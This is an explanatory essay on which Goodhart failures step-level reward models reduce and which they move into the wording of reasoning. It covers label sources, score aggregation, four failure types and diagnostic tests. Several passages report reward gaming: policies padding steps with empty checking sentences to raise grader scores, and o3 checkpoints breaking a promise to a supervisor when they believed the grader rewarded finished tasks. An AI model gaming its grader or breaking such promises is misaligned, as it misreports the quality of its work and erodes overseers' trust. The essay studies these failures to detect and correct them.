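# Which Goodhart failures step-level rewards reduce, and which they move

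## Step-level rewards and the four ways a proxy fails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, and AI researchers now apply it to training. A developer who trains a language model usually cannot compute the goal, so she optimises a proxy, a score that stands in for it. When a model solves problems by writing out its reasoning, the goal is a correct result reached by sound reasoning. The common proxy is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt, usually given for a matching final answer or, in programming, for passing tests. A step-level reward is another proxy, which scores each intermediate step. Its supporters expect it to close gaps between proxy and goal that outcome rewards leave open, while critics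 object that the gaps reopen in the text of the reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example on which the two scores disagree. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's first step multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. Its second step explains that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the final answer, 12.

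The final answer, 12, is correct, so the outcome reward is 1. A person grading step by step would pass the first step and fail the second, because there are not two days in a day. The outcome reward does not reflect that error, but step scores have gaps too. If the solution stopped after its first step, every step in it would be valid and the question would still be unanswered. The verdict on the second step also depends on the grader. A rule that only compares the intermediate numbers with the expected ones would pass both steps, since 6 and 12 match. Step scores also grade only the written text, and the computation inside the network that produced the 12 may have been sound.

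Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but such flaws were not rare. When the same model answered correctly, human raters found at least one reasoning error 19.8 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over raters, and it becomes 7.9 per cent if both raters must see the error and 31.7 per cent if one is enough. Raters therefore disagree a good deal about what a bad step is.

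In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy: given the problem and the steps so far, it produces the next step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two rewards as follows, with x for the problem, z₁ to z_T for the steps and y for the answer:

R_out(x, y) = 1 if a verifier accepts y, otherwise 0

R_proc(x, z, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t depends on x and on the steps up to t

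A step grader assigns the scores r_t, and it may be a person, a rule or a trained model. A trained step grader is a process reward model (PRM). An outcome reward model (ORM) instead learns to predict whether the final answer is right. Developers use step scores in two main ways. In best-of-n, they sample n attempts from a fixed policy and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they update the policy so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the developer optimises the proxy, measured by n or the number of updates.

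A PRM learns from labelled steps. If a step has the label c, which is 1 or 0, and the PRM gives it the probability r, the usual training loss is −[c log r + (1 − c) log(1 − r)], summed over the steps. Minimising this loss trains the PRM only to reproduce the labels, so what a step score means depends on where the labels came from.

### Where step labels come from

Human judgement is the most direct source of step labels. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and told them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if someone would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data because annotators agreed too little or a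 problem was ambiguous, the researchers had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, worked on a much larger scale, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labellers marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, correct and easy to check, positive if it also advanced the solution, and negative otherwise. Early in the project, the solutions grew one approved step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable neutral steps that made little progress. When the researchers later turned the labels into scores, they counted neutral steps as positive, so their grader measures whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. They also stopped labelling at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) justifies this convention on the grounds that after the first error it becomes unclear what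 a correct step would be.

Human labels are expensive, so most of the later work replaces them with Monte Carlo estimates, which come from repeated random trials. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) was an early system of this kind, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) sets out the procedure. A language model, called the completer, receives the first t steps of a solution and finishes it k times, and the method checks how many of the finished versions reach the known answer. The 2024 paper counts the partial solution as correct if any completion succeeds. It also tests the midpoint first. If the completer can still succeed from there, the error lies in the later half, and otherwise it lies in the earlier half. Repeating this finds the first error among M steps with on the order of k log M completions, compared with kM for testing every step. *Beyond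 the First Error* (2025) estimates that labeling nearly a million steps without this search, at eight completions each, takes about 23,040 GPU-hours.

*StepWiser* (2025) averages the results of the completions to estimate the chance of success from that point on, then uses a threshold to turn the average into a yes or no. The threshold can give the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent and to one that lowers it from 60 to 55, so *StepWiser* also tries labels based on the change in that chance.

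The completer introduces its own errors. *Beyond the First Error* points out that a correct step gets a bad label when the completer is too weak to finish from it, and a wrong step gets a good label when the completer corrects the mistake. A more basic limit, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes, is that a Monte Carlo label needs no annotator but still depends on the final answer. It is an outcome reward spread backwards over the steps, so it cannot detect anything that a final-answer check misses.

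The remaining source is a model that writes a critique of the step and ends with a verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys graders of this type, some of which also run code to check a calculation. Critiques are easier for people to inspect but take more compute to produce. What the verdict measures depends on how the judge was instructed or trained. A judge instructed to look for logical errors grades validity. The *StepWiser* judge's critiques may also read like checks of the logic, but its developers trained it by reinforcement learning against Monte Carlo labels, which rewarded it for predicting success.

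The term PRM is used for two different proxies: whether a step is valid and whether it leads to success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines the term by step correctness and mentions the other usage in a footnote. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), from the same month, defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer is correct given the steps so far. The two definitions give opposite grades on the face-mask problem. The sentence about two days in a day is invalid, but a completer that starts from text already containing 12 will almost certainly give 12, the correct answer. The definitions also disagree when the first steps on a hard problem are valid but the completer cannot finish it.

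*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives evidence that the difference shows up in practice. It compares PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, on the verdicts of a language model judge, and on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. When the PRMs picked the best of eight solutions, Monte Carlo labels gave the highest average accuracy and human labels the lowest. On ProcessBench, which tests finding errors in written solutions, the order reversed. Human labels did best with the least data, and Monte Carlo labels did worst with the most. The training sets differed in size and in which models had written the solutions, so these differences may have affected the results. Still, if either the human or the Monte Carlo labels were simply better, they should have done better on both tests.

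### From step scores to one number

A developer has to combine the step scores into one value to rank solutions, and in most training set-ups too. The aggregation rule is part of the proxy. Suppose solution A has four steps that each score 0.9, and solution B has eight steps, of which seven score 0.95 and one, somewhere in the middle, scores 0.2.

| Aggregation rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
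| Sum | 3.6 | 6.85 | B |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.86 | A |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.14 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |

The same step scores can favour either solution, depending on how they are combined. If the step scored 0.2 is a real error and B's answer depends on it, the sum picks the wrong solution and the mean narrowly picks the right one. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) generalises this. Suppose a solution has H steps, each valid with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of valid steps is Hp, while the probability that all of them are valid is p^H. With p = 0.95 and H = 20, the expected number of valid steps is 19, but the probability that all 20 are valid is about 0.36. When a single error invalidates the chain, adding up step scores optimises the wrong quantity.

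Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step scores, which is the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate probabilities and each is conditional on the earlier steps. They note that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. The minimum has no such bias, but it doesn't distinguish one bad step from five equally bad ones. Using only the last step's score makes sense if each score estimates the chance of success given everything written so far, because the last estimate then already takes the earlier steps into account. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) accordingly gives the last position as the usual choice for value functions, which predict future reward. For PRMs, it lists the mean, the minimum and a sum weighted towards later steps.

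How much the method of combining step scores matters depends on what the combined score is used for. Lightman and colleagues used it to select the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, and compared the product with the minimum under both treatments of neutral steps. Accuracy ranged only from 77.4 to 78.2 per cent, so the choice made little difference. But those solutions were already finished, whereas a policy in training can change how many steps it writes. If the step scores are summed, every additional step with a positive score raises the total.

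### Four types of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the most widely used classification of Goodhart failures. In its set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G, which assigns a value to every state of a system, but can compute only a metric M. The regulator therefore admits only states where M is at least a threshold c. Raising c increases optimisation pressure, and a Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse. The paper's four types of failure often occur together, and people who use the classification do not always agree on where a given case belongs.

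Regressional failure needs nothing but noise. The model is

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

and the effect follows from selecting on M. A school that gives a prize for the highest exam mark will find a pupil who knows a lot and who was probably also lucky on the day. If knowledge and luck vary by equal amounts and both follow a normal distribution, a pupil who scores 20 marks above the average is on expectation only 10 marks better than average in knowledge. In this simple model the highest mark is still the best bet, since expected knowledge keeps rising with the mark, only more slowly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

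In extremal failure the error is no longer spread alike over all states. It sits where the proxy takes unusual values, and selection goes straight there. One form is model insufficiency. Someone has learned a simplified relation from ordinary cases, and it is roughly accurate for those. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is best read as whatever the simplification gets wrong in state s. They have in mind something like a straight line or a low-degree polynomial fitted to a more complicated curve: the missing terms are tiny in the observed range and large outside it. The other form is a change of regime, in which the relation itself is different beyond some point a:

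G = M + x where M ≤ a

G = M + y where M > a

Their everyday example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Its readings are a good guide to storm damage only below that limit, and no amount of data from calm days would reveal the problem.

Causal failure requires the regulator to act on states, whereas in the previous failures it only chose among them. The action itself changes the relation between proxy and goal, so the error need not come from uncertainty or a mistake about how the system normally works. Manheim and Garrabrant separate three cases by where the regulator intervenes, and a teacher who wants better marks can produce all of them. First, she can drill general exam technique, which is a shared cause of the results in two different tests. Both results may go up, but with that common factor now fixed, one result predicts the other less well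 than before. Second, she can hand out answers to memorise. Students' answers normally link their knowledge to their marks, but once she sets the answers herself, the marks no longer depend on knowledge. Third, she can alter the marks in the register, which is metric manipulation and has no effect on learning.

Adversarial failure brings in another agent with aims of its own. In the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts beforehand. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, the model is

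M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

Here X is the error in the regulator's metric, and the agent favours states in which M_A is high. If X averages zero, M_A and the agent's goal, G_A, are uncorrelated over all states. But when the regulator selects for high M_R, it also selects for high X. Among the states it selects, high M_A goes with high G_A, so the agent advances its goal by favouring high M_A.

The second form is the cobra effect, in which the regulator creates the incentive itself. The name comes from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call "supposed". British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Formally, the regulator adds its metric to what the agent already wanted:

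G_A (after) = G_A (before) + M_R

The agent then looks for a cause Y of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant (cobra farms, in the story) and increases it. The agent can also do damage without changing any causes, by selecting hard on the metric, which makes regressional or extremal failures worse. A training reward is structured much like the bounty, though people disagree about whether a policy under training counts as an agent in the sense this type of failure requires.

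### The case for process supervision, and the objection to it

Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, made the best-known case for grading steps in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise a system end to end for good results. At the other, they build it from steps people can understand and supervise each step directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare the second kind of system to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could not watch a hundred earlier copies unfold in space, so they relied on their understanding of the parts and the plan for deploying them.

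The essay makes two arguments. The first concerns tasks whose outcomes are unavailable or arrive too late, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research. If people can break such a task into short pieces that make sense on their own, they can supervise the pieces without waiting for the result. The second argument is about Goodhart's law, though Stuhlmüller and Byun do not use the name. Outcome measures do not fully distinguish things that are good from things that seem good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the measures, and if the easiest way to raise them is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, that will eventually happen. A system may avoid this if every component has an understood role and was built to fill it, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call safety by construction. They concede that neural networks are always partly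 outcome-based and that there will be strong pressure to optimise end to end. Lightman and colleagues repeat the argument for PRMs and call process supervision "inherently safer", on the ground that it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using the outcome as a proxy.

The relocation objection to this is that optimising a policy against step scores moves Goodhart failures from the final answer to features of the reasoning text, instead of removing them. A step score is itself a proxy, because a step grader reads text, and text can look like sound reasoning without being the reasoning that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues favour process-based feedback for many purposes, but they also caution that written reasoning does not necessarily represent what happens inside the model, which is one of the objection's premises. The objection has a stronger form, in which all of the failure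 moves, and a weaker form, in which only some of it does.

We can test whether step-level rewards reduce a failure or move it by comparing them with outcome rewards at equal optimisation pressure, one type of failure at a time. Step-level rewards reduce a failure if the gap between proxy and goal is smaller than under the outcome reward. They move it if the gap persists through a different feature, such as the wording of the steps instead of the final answer. They add a failure if a gap appears where the outcome reward had none.

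## How to tell which type a failure belongs to

The type of a failure depends on the developer's choice of goal, proxy and kind of optimisation. If any one of these changes, the same flawed solution can become a different type of failure.

In the face-mask problem, the type of failure depends on the goal. Suppose a developer uses Monte Carlo completions to score the false step about two days in a day. The completer finishes the solution eight times and reaches 12 every time, so the step scores 1, although the completer's real chance of success from that step is 95 per cent. If the goal is a right answer, the failure is regressional, because the score is 0.05 too high by luck and a thousand completions would remove most of the error. If the goal is sound reasoning, the step deserves 0, and more completions would only estimate the chance of a right answer more precisely. The completer succeeds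 because 12 is already on the page. Normally, sound reasoning produces the right number, and the right number produces the high score. If a policy has learned to write the number by any available route, its score no longer depends on its reasoning, and the failure is causal.

The formula that turns step scores into a reward can also change how training fails, so diagnosing a failure requires identifying the formula as well as the grader. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training runs that failed in opposite ways under different formulas. When the reward was 40 per cent average step score and 60 per cent a verdict on the solution, the policy wrote more and more steps and its reward kept rising. Under another formula, with no penalty attached to steps, solutions collapsed to a single step.

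A causal failure requires someone to act on the text, so the kind of optimisation matters. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post that introduced the four types, notes that causal failures disappear if the optimiser only samples and chooses. Best-of-n works this way and leaves the policy unchanged. If it picks a solution that reached 12 through a false step, Manheim and Garrabrant would treat the overlooked route to a high score as an additional source of error that worsens regressional or extremal failures. Reinforcement learning changes the policy that writes the text, so it can produce the high score itself. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of a causal failure, because he thought most AI systems did not act in settings where one would be a problem, but a policy that learns from scores on its own writing does act in such a setting.

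The choice of reinforcement learning method can also affect whether a learner mistakes correlation for cause. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a simple example in which some variables correlate with the goal but do not reliably cause it. These variables misled an off-policy learner, which can learn from data that another policy collected, but not an on-policy learner, which learns from its own current attempts. On-policy training is unlikely to offer the same protection against a faulty step grader, because the learner's feedback on each attempt is the faulty score.

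### Tests for noise, range and wording

Manheim and Garrabrant define the types but don't give a procedure for sorting cases. The four tests here are a synthesis of their definitions and later experiments, and don't appear as a set in any source.

For a regressional failure, the test is whether averaging more independent grades closes the gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind it. If the true score and the grading error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then

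expected true score = average + (proxy score − average) × V_G / (V_G + V_X)

where V_G is the variance of the true score and V_X the variance of the error. Averaging k independent grades divides V_X by k. For the pupil who scored 20 marks above the average in the exam example, keeping up that lead over four exams instead of one raises her expected lead in knowledge from 10 marks to 16.

The averaging test works only if the grades are independent. Averaging repeated scores from a PRM doesn't help if it always gives the same text the same score, and several PRMs trained on the same labels will share many errors. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real settings. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, even when they are scattered haphazardly over solutions, in which case Manheim and Garrabrant would still call the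 resulting failure regressional. So a gap that closes under averaging is regressional, but one that stays open has to be classified with the other tests.

The formula also implies that the true score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues could check this because they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model, the large model's score rose and then fell, so ordinary noise could not be the whole explanation. Heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but not negligible, can produce a fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selecting strongly for a high proxy score drives the goal to its minimum.

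*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failures to interpolating within data and extremal failures to extrapolating beyond it. To identify an extremal failure, the developer checks whether the grader is accurate on ordinary samples but wrong on those from the trained policy. People label steps from the original and trained policies, and the developer compares steps with the same score. Suppose that steps scored around 0.9 are valid 90 per cent of the time in samples from the original policy and 60 per cent of the time in those from the trained one. Selecting for high scores alone would not cause this drop, because it does not change how often steps with a given score are valid.

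A causal failure can produce the same drop, so retraining the grader on labelled samples from the new policy helps identify the cause. If retraining restores the grader's accuracy, the likely cause was that it had seen too few texts of the new kind. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeated retraining would reduce the loss they attribute mainly to extremal failure, but not the regressional part. They derived this from fitted curves under simplifying assumptions and did not run the experiment.

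To find a causal failure, the developer changes the wording or the step boundaries, keeps the reasoning fixed and checks whether the score changes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a simple version of this failure. A hidden variable affects both the quality of a response and its length, while human preference depends only on quality. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality. Length therefore adds information about quality, and the model learns to give it a positive weight. This weight improves predictions as long as nobody manipulates length, but lengthening a response without changing its content also raises its reward. When the simulation removes the part of the other variables that length predicts, the weight falls to about zero.

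For a step grader, the equivalent is to paraphrase a step, split it in two or add an empty remark. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests PRMs with controlled changes, partly because earlier observational work had suggested that they rely on shallow cues of consistency. If the score changes, someone has to judge whether the reasoning stayed the same, which is harder for a paraphrase than for a split. If it did, the grader has a weakness. To call that a failure of training, the developer also has to show that the policy moved towards the wording the grader favours.

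### Reinforcement learning as a cobra effect

Reinforcement learning fits the cobra-effect model closely, because the training score acts as a bounty added to whatever the policy already tended to do. Some set-ups also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy, so the training objective is the new score plus a term that favours the old behaviour. If a step grader gives too much credit to sentences that claim to check a calculation, the policy can learn to produce those sentences for the reward, as people farmed cobras for the bounty.

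Manheim and Garrabrant count cobra effects as adversarial, so by their definition almost any failure that reinforcement learning produces could be adversarial. Gao and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They trained their models with reinforcement learning but expected no such failures in their experiments because the models were too weak.

The disagreement is about what training puts into a policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) lists the main views: a powerful AI might pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three can lead to behaviour that scores well in training, so we cannot tell them apart by the training score. The essay treats a "motivation" as a way to model a system's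 inputs and outputs, without claiming that anything inside the system looks like one.

This section therefore separates blind optimisation from strategic gaming. In blind optimisation, updates reinforce a high-scoring habit, and the policy need not represent the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that never reasons about the reward but always adds a command to skip difficult tests. In strategic gaming, the policy uses what it represents about the grader, or satisfies the grader to further a goal of its own. Below, only strategic gaming counts as adversarial, and the first three tests sort the blind failures.

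The adversarial test changes the policy's beliefs about the grader and checks whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a method for doing this. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a behaviour and the developer or user preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's or user's.

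The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that follows the grader's supposed preference might likewise be trying to serve the user, whom it assumes has the same preference.

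The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. This is good evidence that the late version used its beliefs about the grader, though it comes from a single training run.

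Checking the model's reasoning for mentions of a grader would be easier but less reliable. On evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. A model may also think about how it is graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and then ignore the grader's preferences.

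The method leaves part of the adversarial question open because it does not separate a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. To tell them apart, a developer would have to see what the model does once the grader no longer has influence over it. A null result is also ambiguous, since the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not vary beliefs about a step grader, so using the method for that extends their work.

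### One flawed solution under all four tests

Suppose a policy trained against a step grader is asked what a customer pays for an 80-dollar coat after a shop takes off 25 per cent and then adds 10 per cent tax to the reduced price. The right answer is 66 dollars. The policy correctly reduces the price to 60 in its first step. Its second step reads: "The tax is 10 per cent of 80, which is 8. Checking: 0.1 × 80 = 8, so this step is correct." It then adds 60 and 8 and answers 68. The policy rechecks the multiplication but not whether the tax applies to 80.

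The grader gives the second step 0.9, while a perfect grader of soundness would give it 0. Suppose the tests come out as follows.

| Test | Invented result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores of nine independently trained graders | 0.85 instead of 0.9 | Independent noise explains little |
| Compare steps scored about 0.9 | 88 per cent valid from the original policy, 55 per cent from the trained one | The meaning of the score has changed |
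| Delete the checking sentence | The score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | Most of the score depends on wording |
| Give two copies of the policy opposite beliefs about whether the grader likes checks | They write such sentences in 61 and 59 per cent of steps | No sign of strategic gaming |

On these results, the failure is mainly causal and blind, because the policy has learned a phrase that raises the score without improving the reasoning. It is also partly extremal if the original policy rarely wrote such sentences, and did so mostly after correct calculations, because the grader then had little chance to learn about empty checks. The remaining 0.3 is an ordinary grading mistake about which price the tax applies to, and nothing in the results suggests that training caused it.

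If the two copies had written checks in 90 and 10 per cent of steps, the failure would also be adversarial. The causal result would still stand, because the policy would be using the wording to influence the grader.

### Judging reduced, moved and added

A comparison at equal optimisation pressure requires a measure of that pressure. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in score. KL can also increase when a policy drifts in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the goal. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL to compare different methods, though it gives regular trends within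 one method.

They suggest the proxy score as another measure, and on that scale best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike. But this does not help when the proxies differ, since an outcome reward of 0.8 and an average step score of 0.8 mean different things. The fairest comparison changes only the reward and keeps the method, starting policy, problems and number of samples or updates the same. Step-level rewards give feedback more often, so the same number of updates may still push the policy further, and the comparison is worth repeating at equal KL. It also needs more than one level of optimization pressure, because a reward that helps early in training can do harm later.

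The developer also needs to measure the gap on the same scale for both proxies. One option is to count false passes, which are solutions that the proxy accepts although they do not meet the goal. The developer can set the step grader's threshold so that both proxies accept the same share of the original policy's solutions. Otherwise the stricter proxy would have fewer false passes simply because it rejects more. People who did not supply the training labels then check the accepted solutions for a correct result and sound reasoning. They also make mistakes, but the estimate is fairer if their mistakes are independent of the proxy's. Developers keep test data separate from training data for the same reason.

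Suppose that after 1,000 updates with the outcome reward, 20 of 100 problems end in a false pass, all with correct answers and flawed reasoning. With the step-level reward there are 15 false passes. The developer can compare them problem by problem:

- On 7 of the original 20 problems the policy no longer gets a false pass, so the failure there has been reduced.
- On 6 the old failure remains, a correct answer with flawed reasoning.
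- On 7 the policy now gets a false pass in a new way, for example with a wrong answer and empty checks. These failures have moved.
- On 2 problems that the outcome-trained policy solved soundly, the step-trained policy gets a false pass. These failures have been added.

The total fell by a quarter, but reporting only the total would not show that nine false passes take a new form. Single attempts vary by chance, so a reliable comparison would need several attempts per problem. Similarly, step inflation in *ScalePRM* would count as added only if solutions did not grow in the same way under an outcome reward at the same pressure.

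### Disputes about the four types

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if taller players are better on average, choosing by height still works, and the measure is no worse at the top than elsewhere. The post would reserve the law for failures beyond this unavoidable error. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results partly support both this view and the opposite one. When errors are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, raising the selection threshold keeps raising the expected goal, but the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero. Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart's law by the collapse of the statistical relation, so this case counts under their definition. Someone who cares only about the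 goal can reasonably call it harmless, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "benign".

The same post criticises "adversarial" as too broad and says the types are hard to prove exclusive, because some are defined by statistics and one by agents. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had acknowledged that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. He added that his later analysis treats every failure involving several agents as a single-agent failure brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes why a failure happens and the other types describe how, so a failure can be both causal and adversarial. The other types overlap too. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure, and regard causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure.

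Other typologies sort failures differently. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts them by whether the optimiser was wrong about which variables influence which, the form of that influence, or the distribution of chance factors. Causal failures are mistakes of the first kind and extremal failures are mistakes of the second. In this typology, regressional failure occurs when an action affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call a similar case metric manipulation and class it as causal. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, distinguish three causal structures, one of which involves a confounding factor.

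Majka and El-Mhamdi instead classify failures by their result. Besides the benign case, they describe a case in which the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, a weak form in which the goal stays below its maximum, and a strong form in which it falls to its minimum. This classification shows how much damage a failure does, but not how to repair it. For a step grader, the repair for noise is to collect more independent grades, the repair for a shift in range is to collect fresh labels, and the repair for sensitivity to wording is to use a grader that ignores the wording. None of these repairs is dependable against a policy that adapts to its beliefs about the grader.

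## Regressional failures: how much grading noise averages out over steps

More grades can average out noise if their errors are independent. A step grader gives many grades per solution while an outcome reward gives only one, so step-level rewards should help most with regressional failure. The gain shrinks as the grader repeats its mistakes from step to step, and there may be no gain if the outcome reward had little noise to begin with.

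### One grade or sixteen

Let G be the true quality of a solution and X the grader's error. Both average zero, follow normal distributions and are independent of each other, and the proxy is M = G + X. To find the expected quality of a solution that scored m, choose a number b such that G − bM has no correlation with M. That requires

b = cov(G, M) / var(M) = var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so G − bM averages zero whatever the score was. Therefore

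E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

This is Gao and colleagues' formula with the averages set to zero. The fraction is the shrinkage factor, the share of a lead in score that is, on average, a lead in quality. Any noise pushes it below 1, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure unavoidable, but the problem is much smaller at a factor of 0.95 than at 0.2.

Now suppose a step grader scores n steps and the developer takes the mean. Each step score equals the solution's quality plus an error with variance σ², and any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so

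var(mean error) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0, the noise falls to σ²/n. If ρ is 1, the grader makes the same mistake on every step, and the mean is as noisy as a single grade. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the noise stays above ρσ², however many steps there are.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and there are sixteen steps. A developer samples 1,000 solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 3.24 times the standard deviation of M, and its expected quality is that score times the shrinkage factor.

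| Grading | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade for the whole solution | 4 | 0.20 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 16 step grades, ρ = 0.5 | 2.125 | 0.32 | 5.73 | 1.83 |
| 16 step grades, ρ = 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.62 | 4.13 | 2.54 |
| 16 step grades, independent errors | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.62 | 2.90 |

A perfect grader would find a solution of quality 3.24. With independent errors, step grading achieves about nine tenths of that quality, twice what the single grade achieves. At ρ = 0.5, step grading loses most of that advantage. The sixteen grades then carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ≈ 1.9 independent grades, and an unlimited number of steps would raise the shrinkage factor only from 0.32 to 0.33.

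The example favors step grading because it assumes that a grade for one step measures the quality of the whole solution as precisely as a grade for the whole solution does. Sixteen independent grades of the entire solution would also give 0.80, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the grades are for steps. The gain comes from the number of independent judgements, and splitting a solution into steps is one way to get more of them.

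### Where correlated errors come from

Step errors are correlated when something about a solution pushes all of its step scores the same way. The error on step i can be written as H + Eᵢ, where H is the effect of the grader's habits on this solution and Eᵢ is a fresh slip. The correlation is then

ρ = var(H) / (var(H) + var(Eᵢ))

For example, a grader that overrates confident prose adds a little to the score of every step in a confidently written solution. At ρ = 0.5 in the example above, habits and slips each contribute a variance of 2. Averaging over sixteen steps reduces the slips' contribution to 0.125 but leaves the habits' contribution at 2. Habits do harm only when they favour some solutions over others, because raising every solution's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

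Labelling steps with the final answer in view may create such a habit. *ScalePRM* compares a PRM trained on labels from a language model that saw the correct answer with a PRM trained on majority-vote labels made without it. The first reached an F1 score of 66.4 on ProcessBench and the second reached 67.5, where F1 combines accuracy on sound and on flawed solutions. The researchers attribute the gap to the labelling model being anchored by the correct answer, so that it passes flawed steps in solutions that reach that answer and fails sound steps in solutions that don't. That would shift the labels for every step of a solution in the same direction. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 1.1 points is weak evidence for it.

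The majority vote is better evidence of how much noise repetition removes. A model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution sixteen times, and each step received the verdict that most checks gave it. The researchers also annotated 75 solutions, containing 788 steps, without seeing the model's labels. A single check agreed with their annotations on 76 per cent of steps, and the majority vote agreed on 89 per cent. Because the vote averages repeated grades of the same step, this result reflects noise in the grader's verdicts and doesn't show how well errors cancel between different steps.

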